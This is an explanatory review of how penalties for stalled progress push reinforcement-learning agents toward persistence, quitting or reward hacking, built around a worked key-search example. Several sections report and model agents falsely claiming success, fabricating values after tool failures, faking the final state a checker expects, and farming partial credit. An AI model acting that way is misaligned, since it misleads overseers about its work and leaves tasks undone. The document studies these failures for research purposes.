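# How penalties for stalled progress shape persistence, quitting and reward hacking in agents

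## Progress, penalties and the three responses

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software, called an agent, acts in an environment, receives numbers that score its actions, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever scored well. Positive numbers are called rewards and negative numbers penalties. Engineers have used the method to build champion game players and control robots, and since 2022 it has become a central stage in training large language models.

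Agents in training often get stuck. They repeat an action that has already failed, or loop until time runs out. One remedy is to penalize steps that make no progress. An agent can avoid the penalty by searching better, by stopping its search, or by making the job look done when it isn't.

The running example is a robot that must find a key somewhere in an office building. It can walk through doors, open drawers, radio its trainer to report success or failure, or switch itself off. Bringing back the key earns a reward of 1.

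### Episodes, return and the shape of rewards

The robot's policy is the rule that turns what it has observed so far into its next action, usually by way of probabilities. An episode is one complete search, from the front door to whatever ends it. The return is the sum of the rewards and penalties over the episode, and training pushes the agent to raise it. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, write the return from a given moment as

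G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a key 100 steps away is worth about 0.37 now. Discounting shrinks distant penalties too, with some odd results. Kwiatkowski, Pettré and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Function Design for Crowd Simulation via Reinforcement Learning*, considered simulated pedestrians who pay for the energy they use. At a typical discount factor of about 0.99, they calculated, the best policy can be to stand still. The effort of walking falls due at once, while the cost of arriving late comes near the end of the episode and hardly counts.

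For a language model, the policy is the model itself, and Yang and colleagues note that trainers commonly set γ to 1. The simplest episode is one written answer. For agents that browse or write code, Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, puts episodes at 10 to more than 100 turns, with a reply from the environment at each turn and typically one reward at the end of the episode.

*Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a standard software interface for reinforcement learning environments, distinguishes termination, where the agent reaches a final state, from truncation, where a time limit ends the episode. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) argues that if a policy is meant to work beyond the time limit, the learning algorithm should treat a truncated episode as one that could have continued. The effect of penalties also depends partly on whether the agent can end the episode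 itself. A robot that can switch itself off can stop the penalties, but one that can only stand still may keep receiving them until the time limit.

A reward for the key alone is a sparse reward, and the robot learns nothing from it until it finds the key by chance. A shaped reward adds smaller rewards or penalties along the way, which can help or hurt. In *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) trained simple learners on a chain of 60 positions. The learners learned the task much faster with a carefully designed reward scheme than with another that also put a value on every position.

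### Four penalties that look alike

A step cost is a fixed penalty for every step, useful or not, so the trainer only has to count steps to apply it. Sowerby and colleagues use a textbook grid in which the reward is −0.04 for each step, +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling into lava.

A no-progress penalty applies only to steps that a detector classifies as bringing the agent no closer to the goal or revealing nothing new. *Think before Go* (2026) combines two penalties in a navigation agent, one that grows with the distance travelled and another for returning to a spot already visited. The agent would incur only the distance penalty when moving down a new corridor, but both penalties when walking back.

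*Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (Dupty, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest penalty for stalled progress in language models. The agent does household tasks in a text environment, searching rooms for objects. It loses one fortieth of the reward for success each time the text it receives repeats something it has already read in that episode. The paper proves that, for episodes of a given length, minimizing this penalty is equivalent to maximizing the number of different observations the agent sees. The length condition matters because an agent that can leave early can also reduce its repeats by doing so.

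Withholding a reward from a stalled agent is milder than penalizing it. *ViStep-RL* (2026) rewards an agent for the change in a progress score, so losing ground and regaining it earns nothing overall, and penalizes errors separately. An agent that stalls without making errors receives neither a reward nor a penalty.

An agent receives a penalty for not finishing in time only once, at the deadline. Kwiatkowski and colleagues scaled this penalty to the energy each pedestrian would still have needed to reach its goal, which they estimated in two ways. When they assumed the best possible walking speed, the penalty was so lenient that some agents moved slowly towards the goal until time ran out. They also tried using the agent's own average speed towards the goal. An agent that had walked away from its goal then had a negative speed, which turned the penalty into a reward until the designers set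 a minimum.

The remaining kind of penalty punishes a specific bad action, such as forcing a locked door. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) apply these penalties to acts that can be detected with a simple rule, like a destructive computer command or a phone call outside business hours. They advise against penalising lack of progress at all, because an agent can most easily avoid unproductive steps by doing nothing.

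| Penalty | When the robot pays | What the trainer must measure | Price of standing still |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step cost | Every step | The number of steps | The charge, at every step |
| No-progress penalty | On a step that brings it no nearer the key or shows it nothing new | Nearness to the key, or novelty | The charge, if the detector treats an unchanged view as a stall |
| Penalty for not finishing | Once, at the deadline | Whether it has the key, and sometimes how much work remains | The full charge at the deadline |
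| Bad-action penalty | When it forces a door | Whether that act took place | Nothing |

Real training setups mix these. *MAGE* (2026) gives 10 for success, −10 for failure and 0 for an episode with no clear result, with smaller penalties for invalid actions (0.5) and long responses. Before those smaller penalties, an inconclusive episode scores 10 points higher than a clear failure. If an agent trained this way became timid, it would be hard to know which of these numbers was the cause.

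### Why progress is hard to measure

To measure progress by distance, the trainer has to know where the key is. Straight-line distance can also mislead, because the robot may be one metre from the key with a wall in between. *Think before Go* uses the length of the shortest walkable route, which accounts for the wall but still requires a known goal. With either measure, the robot gets no credit for finding a drawer empty, which narrows the search without bringing the robot closer to the key.

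A novelty test gives that credit too freely, since it counts thirty broom cupboards as thirty discoveries. It also penalizes the robot for crossing the lobby again on its way to an unexplored wing. Dupty and colleagues compare texts word for word, which suits an environment that always describes the same situation in the same way. They acknowledge that free-form or noisy descriptions would need a more sophisticated method. For example, if the description of the lobby included the time on a running clock, a word-for-word comparison would count every look at the lobby as new.

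For written reasoning, *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) counts a step as progress if it raises the model's confidence in the correct answer above its previous best. This works when the trainer already has the answer. *My FAULT* (2026) labels only invalid actions and actions that get the reply "Nothing happens." Even these labels identify wasted steps but don't show that a better step would have changed the outcome.

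Difficulty in checking progress is common. Zhang examined 42 methods for working out which of a language model's actions deserve credit, and 32 of them had to deal with intermediate steps that can't be checked or can be checked only by proxy. Li and Shi go further, arguing that judging progress is itself the problem the agent has to solve, and that the agent eventually learns to fool a trained judge of progress.

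### Telling the responses apart in a log

Persistence means continuing honest attempts after failures. Episode length is a poor guide to it. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026), agents had to follow an unmarked path and paid 1/128 for every step off it. Their episodes ran the full 128 steps, with a success rate of zero. They had learned to potter about on squares they knew to be safe. (The charge fell on a specific kind of misstep, so this was not a no-progress penalty.)

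What the agent finds at each step is better evidence. Dupty and colleagues record how often an observation repeats an earlier one, how often the agent returns to a place it has visited, and what share of its information-gathering actions reveal something new. These measures distinguish a robot that tries the same locked door forty times from one that tries forty different doors, even though the first robot is also persisting in a minimal sense.

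Quitting means ending honest attempts without the reward. The robot may honestly report failure by radioing that it cannot find the key. It may silently do nothing, either by switching itself off or by standing in the lobby. Or it may stop looking and falsely announce that it has the key.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) sorts the endings of failed runs by comparing the agent's last claim with the actual state of the environment. Among 1,730 failed customer-service runs by models from eight families, 36% ended in a false claim of success and 44% in an honest admission of failure or a handover to a human; the rest were ambiguous. In a second set of tasks, where agents filed a formal status, they filed "success" in 1,425 failed runs and "fail" in 454. Advani set aside another 3,120 runs in which the agent stopped midway and filed nothing. These counts describe how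 trained agents behave, and they don't show whether penalties caused that behaviour.

Falsely claiming success is a form of reward hacking, which means obtaining the reward in a way that does not do the intended task. An agent that honestly reports failure gives up the reward, while any grader that relies on the agent's word will reward a false claim of success. Training would then strengthen both the false claim and the decision to stop looking. *Tmax* (2026) describes an agent that could not find the files its task required, reasoned that the evaluation probably checked the final state, and tried to create that state by hand. It scored zero, so logs should record attempts at reward hacking separately from the rewards received.

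A false claim in a log has the form of a reward hack, but it takes a further experiment to show that the pursuit of reward produced it. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that agents whose software tools had failed asserted a value they did not have, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10–25% of cases. When they were told plainly that the tool had failed, they reported the failure honestly. Agents in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) overclaimed with no pressure or instruction to lie.

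*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes two other kinds of reward hack, which overlap. In the first, the reward signal is flawed and the agent can earn reward without doing the intended task, as when a robot sent to fetch a key brings back any piece of metal that trips the key detector. In the second, the environment lacks a constraint that the designers took for granted, and the robot gets hold of the trainer's spare key. Agents can also exploit shaped rewards, which give credit for partial progress. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that models often repeat early reasoning steps to "farm" partial credit, and it adds a penalty for loops to counter this.

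### Scoring attempts against each other

Much current training of language-model agents is group-relative, meaning that the model attempts the same task several times and each attempt's score is its return minus the group's average. Li and Shi point out that if every attempt fails and only success is rewarded, all the scores are zero and the model learns nothing. A penalty for stalling makes the scores differ. For example, if four searches all miss the key, with 0, 4, 8 and 12 stalled steps at a fortieth of a point each, their returns are 0, −0.1, −0.2 and −0.3. The average is −0.15, so the scores run from +0.15 down to −0.15. Training then favours the search with no stalls, whether the robot looked into a dozen new rooms or switched itself off at the front door. Many versions of this method also divide by the spread of the group's returns, so whenever all the attempts fail, a tiny penalty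 affects training as much as a large one.

### Nonreward, extinction and punishment

Psychologists have studied missing rewards in animals for a century, and their terms distinguish between situations that the word "penalty" does not. Nonreward here means the absence of a reward that the animal expected. Green, Leibenluft and colleagues (2026), in *Frustrative nonreward*, distinguish it from the absence of a reward when the animal expected nothing. A robot that has never found a key is in the second situation. If it has found the key in the same drawer a thousand times and now finds the drawer empty, it is closer to the first.

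Extinction is the decline of a learned behaviour after its reward has stopped. The old learning survives extinction, which *The amygdala* describes as a new, context-dependent memory that inhibits the original one. Punishment adds something unpleasant. *Context-induced relapse after extinction versus punishment* explains that in the standard experiment, the animal's response still brings food or a drug but now also brings a shock. According to *Renewal and reacquisition of substance-associated relapse*, the two procedures engage partly distinct motivational and neural processes.

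A penalty for stalling matches neither procedure. The robot that opens an empty drawer for the second time gets no key and is also penalized for looking, which amounts to punishment on top of nonreward. In the closest laboratory parallel that Green and colleagues review, people expect to win money but lose some instead on 60% of trials, even when they answer correctly. Unlike those participants, who can't prevent their losses, the robot can avoid its penalty by behaving differently.

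### Three answers

An agent penalized for stalled progress may respond in one of three ways. It may explore options it has not tried, because repeating itself brings a penalty. It may learn to stop, because each further attempt risks a penalty while stopping risks little or nothing. Or, when honest attempts keep bringing penalties and seldom succeed, it may learn to satisfy the progress detector or the final check without completing the task.

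A penalty for stalling can help or hurt an agent, depending on whether stalling also ends the episode. *Dialogue Telemetry* (2026) tested a stalling penalty on agents that gather information by asking questions. When stalling also ended the episode, agents trained without the penalty failed to solve the task. When stalling didn't end the episode, the penalty made agents over-cautious, and they did better without it.

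## How a penalty changes the choice between trying, stopping and cheating

A short calculation shows whether trying, stopping or cheating earns an agent the most reward, and how that changes as the penalty grows. It assumes an ideal agent that knows all its options and always takes the best one. Training pushes real agents toward the same choice, but they don't always learn to make it.

### What each option is worth

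Bringing back the key still earns the robot a reward of 1. Each honest try, such as searching one room, succeeds with probability p and carries an expected total penalty of c for stalled steps. If the penalty is 0.01 per stalled step and a search contains two such steps on average, c is 0.02. Stopping honestly earns q. Using the loophole, such as handing in a look-alike key, earns H on average, allowing for the risk of getting caught. If the robot earns 1 from the fake four times in five and loses 1 otherwise, H is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

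Let V be the value of trying until the key turns up. The next try costs c. With probability p it brings in 1, and otherwise the robot is back where it started, with V still ahead of it:

V = −c + p + (1 − p)V, so V = 1 − c/p.

The last term is the expected bill, since a success takes 1/p tries on average and each try costs c.

If p = 0.05, the search needs 20 tries on average and V = 1 − 20c. Suppose also that q = 0 and H = 0.6. With no penalty, honest search is worth 1, more than either quitting or cheating. At c = 0.02 it is worth 0.6, the same as the loophole, and any higher penalty makes cheating the better choice. A robot with no loophole keeps searching until c exceeds 0.05, because quitting is worth 0. Penalties between 0.02 and 0.05 therefore leave a robot searching honestly if it has no loophole, but make cheating the better choice if it has one. The penalty of 0.025 points that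 Dupty and colleagues applied to each repeated observation would fall in this range if each try contained one repeat.

In general, trying is worthwhile as long as c < p(1 − m), where m is the larger of q and H. The penalty therefore determines how long the agent tries, and whichever of q and H is larger determines whether it then stops honestly or cheats. That second choice doesn't depend on c, so raising the reward for an honest stop above H would replace cheating with stopping at any penalty. However, a larger m also lowers the penalty at which the agent gives up trying.

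A real no-progress penalty would normally not apply to the try that succeeds. Leaving out that penalty changes V to 1 − c(1 − p)/p and moves the two thresholds only slightly, to about 0.021 and 0.053.

### When the agent doesn't know its odds

If the robot knows p, the next try after a failure is as good as the last, so it either never starts searching or searches until it succeeds. An agent that doesn't know p has a reason to lower its estimate of p after every failure.

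Suppose that before the first try, every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely (a uniform prior). For a given p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, so a run of failures makes low values of p more credible. Averaging p with those weights gives

mean of p after n failures = ∫p(1 − p)ⁿdp / ∫(1 − p)ⁿdp = 1/(n + 2),

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. The estimate starts at 1/2 and falls to 1/3 after one failure and 1/20 after eighteen.

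If one more try succeeds, the robot gets a reward of 1 instead of the fallback m. After n failures, another try is therefore worth making while (1 − m)/(n + 2) is greater than c. At c = 0.02, a robot with no loophole breaks even after 48 failures and stops. With the loophole available, success gives the robot only 0.4 more than cheating, so it cheats after 18 failures. At c = 0.1, the robot stops after 8 failures without the loophole and cheats after 2 with it.

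The table adds the chance that the robot finds the key before giving up, if the true odds are 1 in 20 per try.

| Penalty per try | Loophole worth 0.6? | Failures before giving up | What it does then | Chance of finding the key first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | No | 48 | Stops | 91% |
| 0.02 | Yes | 18 | Cheats | 60% |
| 0.1 | No | 8 | Stops | 34% |
| 0.1 | Yes | 2 | Cheats | 10% |

Bad luck can also make the robot cheat on an easy task. If p is really 0.5 and c is 0.1, honest search is worth 0.8, well above the value of the loophole. But the first two tries both fail a quarter of the time, and the robot then cheats, which is not a mistake given what it knew.

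Cruder rules for giving up do worse. Kuang and Leung (2019), in *Performance Dynamics and Termination Errors in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed a learner that gives up as soon as its bad results equal or outnumber its good ones. If the good results would eventually outnumber the bad by k to 1, the chance of giving up wrongly is 2/(k + 1), which is still a third when k is 5.

A uniform prior also treats the task as almost certainly possible. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models an agent that lacks a piece of information and can either search old records or ask a human. The records may not contain the answer, and each failed search makes that more likely. In the paper's worked example, there is a 60% chance that the answer is in the records, and if it is there, each search finds it half the time. The chance that the next search succeeds starts at 30% and drops to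 about 4% after four failures.

If the robot held those beliefs about the key, at c = 0.02 it would stop after 6 failures instead of 48, or cheat after 4 instead of 18. Suspecting that a task is impossible shortens honest effort much more than suspecting that it is hard.

Wang and colleagues also prove that once their agent has no other work to do, it needs to track only the number of failed searches. The higher the fee for asking, the more failures it accepts before it asks. It asks at once when the fee is 1.5 or less, after three failures when the fee is 8, and after six when the fee is 60. Their agent has no way to cheat, so a high fee simply keeps it searching. With a loophole available, a high fee would instead leave the robot choosing between further search and the fake key.

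### Why looking one step ahead is enough

The rule above compares only the next try with giving up now. That could be short-sighted, since a try that isn't worth making on its own might be worth making as the first of several.

*Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a textbook chapter on optimal stopping, gives the condition under which this can't happen. A problem is monotone if, once the one-step rule calls for stopping, it calls for stopping at every later stage, whatever happens in between. The key search meets this condition because each failure lowers the estimate of p and a success ends the search. Suppose the next try has an expected loss, and the robot considers making two. It would make the second only if the first failed, when success would be less likely, so the second try, and any after it, would also have an expected loss.

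The chapter proves the result for problems with a fixed last stage by working backwards from that stage. It extends the proof to open-ended problems under extra conditions, which hold when the payoff is a bounded reward minus a penalty that only accumulates, as in the key search.

Proofreading, one of the chapter's examples, works the same way. Each reading of a text costs c₁, each misprint left in costs c₂, and each reading catches, on average, a fixed share of the remaining misprints. The best policy is to stop once the next reading is expected to catch c₁/c₂ misprints or fewer.

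The argument fails if a failed try can improve the odds. A drawer without the key might contain a note saying which floor the key is on. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) makes this point about agents that can pass a problem to someone else for a fee. A one-step rule leaves out the possibility that continuing will produce evidence that resolves the problem without the fee. If an optimal policy exists, continuing is right whenever the one-step rule favors it, but following the rule can mean stopping too soon. On tasks that offer clues along the way, an ideal agent would therefore search longer than the table suggests.

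### Impossible tasks favour cheating without any penalty

If the key isn't in the building, p is 0, so honest search earns nothing even with no penalty (c = 0). The loophole still earns 0.6, so cheating remains the better choice.

The robot still has to act as though the task were impossible, but a robot with the uniform prior never would if tries carried no penalty and time were unlimited. Its estimate of p would shrink but never reach 0, so it would search forever. If tries carry no penalty but there is a deadline, the best plan is to search honestly until the last moment and then hand in the fake. This plan ends in cheating in every episode on an impossible task, and in 36% of episodes when the robot has 20 tries, each with a 1 in 20 chance of success.

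A tight deadline can favour cheating even when the task is hard but possible. Suppose making the fake key takes the whole episode, so the robot has to choose at the front door whether to make it or search for the real one. With ten unpenalised tries at odds of 1 in 20, the robot has a 40% chance of finding the key, which is worse than a loophole that gives a reward of 0.6. With twenty tries the chance rises to 64%, which makes honest search slightly better than the loophole.

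Training can also teach an agent to fake results without the agent estimating p. Over many episodes on impossible tasks, honest searches get a reward of 0 or less and fakes get 0.6 on average, so training strengthens whatever led to the fakes.

### What group-relative training reinforces

Group-relative training uses only each attempt's advantage, meaning its score relative to the group's average, and never computes V. Suppose four attempts all fail, with 5, 10, 20 and 25 stalled steps and a penalty of 0.01 per stalled step. The average return is −0.15. If the agent instead ends the fourth attempt by handing in a fake key after the 25 stalled steps and earns 1, that attempt's return becomes 0.75 and the average rises to 0.10.

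| Attempt | Stalled steps | Advantage if all four fail | Advantage if the fourth cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | +0.10 | −0.15 |
| 2 | 10 | +0.05 | −0.20 |
| 3 | 20 | −0.05 | −0.30 |
| 4 | 25 | −0.10 | +0.65 |

When all four attempts fail, training reinforces the one with the fewest stalled steps. If the fourth attempt cheats instead, training discourages all three honest failures, including the one it would otherwise have reinforced. Finding the real key after 25 stalled steps would have given the fourth attempt the same advantage as cheating, +0.65.

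The cheat in the fourth attempt would score highest even without a penalty, at +0.75 against −0.25 for each of the others. The penalty lowered its score because the cheat came late. If the first attempt had cheated instead, after only five stalled steps, it would have scored +0.85. A penalty for stalling therefore gives an early cheat a larger advantage than a late one.

Groups in which every attempt fails are common early in training. Li and Shi found that, on one set of file-handling tasks where only success earned a reward, 65% of training iterations had no effect because of such groups. With a stalling penalty, many of those iterations would instead train the agent to fail with fewer stalled steps.

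The advantages in the table are not divided by the group's standard deviation, as they would be in GRPO, a widely used method described in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026). Under GRPO, the four failures have advantages of +1.26, +0.63, −0.63 and −1.26, and these values stay almost the same if the penalty per stalled step is 0.001 instead of 0.01.

*APR* (Chang, Zhu et al., 2026) derives this result for groups of correct answers that differ only in how much redundant checking follows the answer. The same algebra applies when all the attempts fail, but not once an attempt cheats, because the cheat's large return then accounts for most of the spread. In the example, the gap between the first and third attempts shrinks from 1.90 to 0.40.

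For this reason Chang and colleagues preferred DAPO, a variant that trains only on groups containing both correct and incorrect answers. In the key search, that filter would discard the group of four failures but keep the group with the fake key, because the checker counts the fake as correct.

They also penalized redundant checking only in correct answers. They reasoned that if a complete wrong answer could score lower than an answer cut off by the length limit, the model would have an incentive to run into the limit. This applies the decision model's comparison of exits to answering wrongly and not answering at all.

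### Where real training departs from the model

The model assumes that the robot knows about the loophole. Training can only reinforce behaviour that the agent actually produces, so a loophole worth 0.6 has no effect until the agent happens to use it. Li and Shi showed how strict this limit can be in an experiment on an honest behaviour. Their agent had to read an access-control file and request permission before writing to a protected file; otherwise the write appeared to succeed but did nothing. The untrained model never read the access file, even when its prompt contained the rule. Every method that relied on reward alone ended with a success rate of zero. After a single demonstration, the agent succeeded on every held-out task.

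However, a loophole doesn't have to turn up often to be reinforced. If one attempt in a hundred finds it, about 4% of groups of four will contain an example, and the cheat will get a large positive score in each. A penalty could lower this rate by shortening attempts, which leaves less time to stumble on a loophole, or raise it by making the agent vary its behaviour and try stranger things.

The model also assumes that the agent updates its estimates correctly and acts on them. Choosing a prior already requires a guess, and the same difficulty arises outside training. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) treats repeated sampling from a language model as opening boxes, with a fixed amount subtracted from the reward for each box opened, and has to assume that the unknown reward distribution belongs to a known family.

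Actual agents often fail at a more basic level, because they keep using a tool they have judged useless. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents a search tool that had stopped returning anything useful. The agents judged its results useless 97–100% of the time, yet after five such judgments in a row, five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and answered one of them unprompted. When the researchers forced it to answer, it got 114 right.

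Zhang and colleagues then told the models in the prompt that each search carried a penalty of 0.05 and a correct answer earned 1. The smaller models kept searching until the deadline, and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered almost every question regardless of the evidence. An ideal agent would instead stop after a number of failures that depended on the size of the penalty. Because the penalty was stated in the prompt and not applied in training, the result shows only that agents can't be relied on to work out when to stop on their own. Training might still produce the right behaviour by rewarding it directly.

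In these experiments, the budget mattered more than the evidence. When the smaller models knew they had eight actions, most of their answers on a failing source came on the eighth. Doubling the budget moved the answers to the sixteenth. In the decision model with known odds, by contrast, the number of tries left doesn't affect whether the next one is worthwhile, provided the robot can still take its fallback at the end.

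Finally, the model penalises every honest try, but whether a real penalty does so depends on the detector. Dupty and colleagues analyse environments in which every failed action produces the same message. The first failure isn't penalised, but each later one counts as a repeated observation, even if the agent is trying something new. If every locked door gave the same message, a robot would be penalised for each new one after the first. If every door gave a different message, c would be 0 for a robot that never repeated itself, as long as it had new places to look, and the penalty would give it no reason to stop or cheat.

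## The case that penalties keep agents searching

The robot in the decision model was given the values of searching, stopping and cheating. A robot at the start of training lacks this information, and it may have no record of which doors it has already tried. A penalty for each step can supply that record, and the best argument that penalties sustain honest search builds on this.

### How a step cost points a beginner at untried actions

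*Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Koenig and Simmons, 1993) made the argument precise for Q-learning, a method that stores a number for every action in every place. The number estimates the total reward from taking that action and then acting as well as possible. After each action, the learner replaces that action's number with the reward it just received plus the highest number in the place it has reached. It then takes the action with the highest number there.

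Suppose four rooms, A to D, are in a row. The robot starts in A, and the key is in D. All the robot's numbers start at 0, each step carries a penalty of 1, there is no discounting, and reaching the key ends the episode. To make the search as hard as possible, suppose the robot turns back whenever two numbers are equal.

| Step | Move | Number stored for that move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A to B | −1 + 0 = −1 |
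| 2 | B to A | −1 − 1 = −2 |
| 3 | A to B | −1 + 0 = −1 |
| 4 | B to C | −1 + 0 = −1 |
| 5 | C to B | −1 − 1 = −2 |
| 6 | B to C | −1 + 0 = −1 |
| 7 | C to D | −1 + 0 = −1 |

Step 2 took the robot the wrong way, but it also left "go back" with a value of −2 in room B, while "go on" had a value of 0. So when the robot returned to B, it chose "go on".

Now suppose the key is worth 1 and steps carry no penalty. Every number stays at 0 until the robot first reaches D, so a move it has made fifty times has the same number as one it has never made. If it still turned back on ties, it would walk between A and B forever. If it broke ties by tossing a coin, it would need nine steps on average to reach D, which is tolerable only because the row is short.

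Suppose a robot starts in the lobby of a tower and must find a key on the 20th floor. One staircase leads from the lobby to the first floor. Each of the first 19 floors has two unmarked staircases, one going up a floor and the other going back to the lobby. A robot that chooses between them by coin toss will take about 1.6 million staircases on average to find the key. A robot that is penalized for each staircase it takes will need at most 609, however it breaks ties.

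That limit follows from the stored numbers. In the table, the final values of the five moves (−1, −2, −1, −2 and −1) add up to −7, and the robot took seven steps. In any building where each move always leads to the same place and never leaves the robot where it was, the numbers add up to minus the steps the robot has taken when it first reaches the key. No move's number can fall below minus the length of the shortest route to the key that begins with that move. A building with n places has at most about n² different moves, and each move's number can fall only to about −n, so the limit on steps grows as n³.

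*Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information* (Koenig, 1997) compares this n³ limit with the random walk that results from rewarding only the goal, which can take a number of steps exponential in n. *Exploration with and without a Map* (Koenig and Simmons) proves that no learner that starts with no knowledge of the building can improve on n³ growth in the worst case. It also shows that a learner that draws a map does much better in some buildings. Q-learning compares only the numbers in the current room, so it can move through familiar rooms for a long time before it reaches an untried door.

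### High starting values do the work

In the four-room example, 0 was an optimistic guess, because no route to the key is worth more than −1 when every step carries a penalty of 1. Each try replaced a guess that was too high with a lower number, so the untried actions kept looking best. Koenig shows that a learner can explore the same way without the penalty. If the key is worth 1, steps carry no penalty, distant rewards are discounted and all the guesses start at 1, the learner explores exactly as the penalized one does until it finds the key.

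Low starting values reverse the effect. At a discount factor of 0.9, a penalty of 1 at every step forever adds up to −10. If the robot's value estimates all start at −20, the estimate for the first action it tries becomes −1 + 0.9 × (−20) = −19. That is higher than the −20 for each untried action, so the robot will prefer to repeat what it has already done. The penalty therefore encourages exploration only when the starting estimates are higher than the returns the robot actually gets.

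Neural networks usually start with estimates of future reward near 0, which is optimistic if all rewards are negative. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) shows that subtracting a constant from every reward has the same effect as raising a network's starting estimates. Adding a constant does the opposite and makes the learner stick to familiar actions. In a maze with a reward only in the far corner, the agent learned faster with the subtraction than with a bonus for visiting rarely seen places.

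A step cost also makes good and bad actions easier to tell apart. Sowerby and colleagues replicated the advantage of step costs on their chain of 60 positions and calculated how much better the best action was than the next best. The gap was about 0.0024 with a reward only at the goal and 0.0485 with a cost of 1 per step. Because the second gap was roughly twenty times larger, errors in the learner's estimates were less likely to hide the difference.

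The guarantee weakens when actions have uncertain results. An unlucky first try can make a good action's estimated value too low, and a learner that always picks the action with the highest estimated value may never try it again. Koenig describes this problem and leaves the bounds for such environments to future work.

### Mountain Car

Mountain Car is a standard test in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth in a valley to build up enough speed to get out. In *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search*, Zhou, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2026) made the valley deeper on one side, so that the car could spend a long time there without coming near the exit. A neural network learned to drive the car under two reward schemes. One gave a reward of 1 at the goal and nothing elsewhere, and the other gave a penalty of 1 for every step.

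The researchers mainly studied resets, which return the car to its starting point at random moments. Under the goal-only reward, occasional resets sped up learning because the car reached the goal more often. With a penalty for each step, the learning curves for different reset rates largely overlapped, and very frequent resets slightly hurt learning. Zhou and colleagues conclude that finding the goal was no longer the main bottleneck, since the network got a learning signal from every step whether or not the car reached it.

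This is indirect support for step costs. The researchers tuned the learning rate, the amount of random exploration and another training setting separately for each scheme, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rewards. The comparison is large, with 2,048 independent training runs per reset rate. But the penalty was a step cost, which applied equally to useful and useless swings.

### Charging only for going back

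*Cyclophobic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) comes closer to a no-progress penalty. Its learner receives a fixed penalty whenever it circles back to something it has already observed. In one test, the learner had to get through a locked door in a grid to reach the goal. After 10,000 training steps, learners that explored randomly or received a bonus for rare observations had not reached the goal. A learner with optimistic starting values got into the second room but no further. The learner with the penalty reached the goal, even without the extra close-up views of the grid that the optimistic and bonus learners had.

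Trained from scratch on six grid tasks, the penalized learner was much faster than its competitors on three. It struggled where objects came in many colours. A penalty for repetition works only as well as the learner can recognise a place it has already visited, and this learner stored its values in a table that treated a corridor with a red ball and the same corridor with a blue ball as unrelated. When the researchers gave all the objects one colour, the learner needed less experience than a strong neural method on two of the harder corridor tasks, but the neural method was ahead again once the colours were restored.

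### A controlled test on a language model

Q-learning updates its value estimates during the search, so a penalty for a wrong turn can affect the agent's next choice in the same room. In the usual training of a language model, the weights stay fixed during an episode and change only after a batch of episodes, so a penalty has to teach a general habit of not repeating what has failed. A language model also starts with strong preferences from earlier training rather than uniformly optimistic guesses. The 1993 proof therefore doesn't apply to language models, and whether penalties keep them searching has to be settled by experiment.

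Dupty and colleagues ran the most direct experiment so far. Each time their agent repeats an observation, it receives a penalty equal to 1/40 of the success reward. New observations bring no penalty or reward, so the agent can't collect rewards just by seeking them out.

The agent was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model with about 1.5 billion parameters, trained in two environments. ALFWorld is a text-based household where a typical task is to find a butter knife, clean it and put it on a table within 50 actions. The agent learns what a drawer or fridge contains only by going there or opening it. WebShop is a simulated online store with a million products, where the agent has 15 actions to find and buy what a customer has described.

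The fully trained agent completed 94.0% of ALFWorld tasks and 78.3% of WebShop tasks, compared with 90.6% and 67.1% for ProxMO, the strongest earlier method in the comparison. The researchers quoted ProxMO's published figures without rerunning the method, and the training algorithms also differed, so the penalty may not account for the whole improvement.

A smaller ALFWorld experiment does isolate the effect of penalizing repeats. The researchers trained two agents from the same model with identical settings, the same random seed and the same sequence of games, but penalized only one of them for repeats. After 100 training steps, both agents played the same 128 episodes in household scenes like those used in training, and another 128 in scenes they had never seen.

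| Measure | Seen scenes, no penalty | Seen scenes, penalty | Unseen scenes, no penalty | Unseen scenes, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps that repeat an earlier observation | 59.3% | 37.0% | 61.8% | 36.6% |
| Different locations visited per episode | 4.7 | 6.2 | 4.9 | 6.9 |
| Episodes in which the agent came across the object it needed | 76.6% | 87.5% | 64.8% | 85.9% |
| Recovery: valid action straight after an invalid one | 47.2% | 59.9% | 50.8% | 64.2% |
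| Task completed | 39.1% | 57.8% | 34.4% | 52.3% |

On the seen scenes, the penalized agent completed 74 tasks and the other agent 50. In one game on an unseen scene, both agents picked up a mug they had to cool. The penalized agent took it to the fridge and finished the task in eight steps. The other agent kept issuing a command to go where it already was, and the game replied "Nothing happens" to 31 of its 50 steps.

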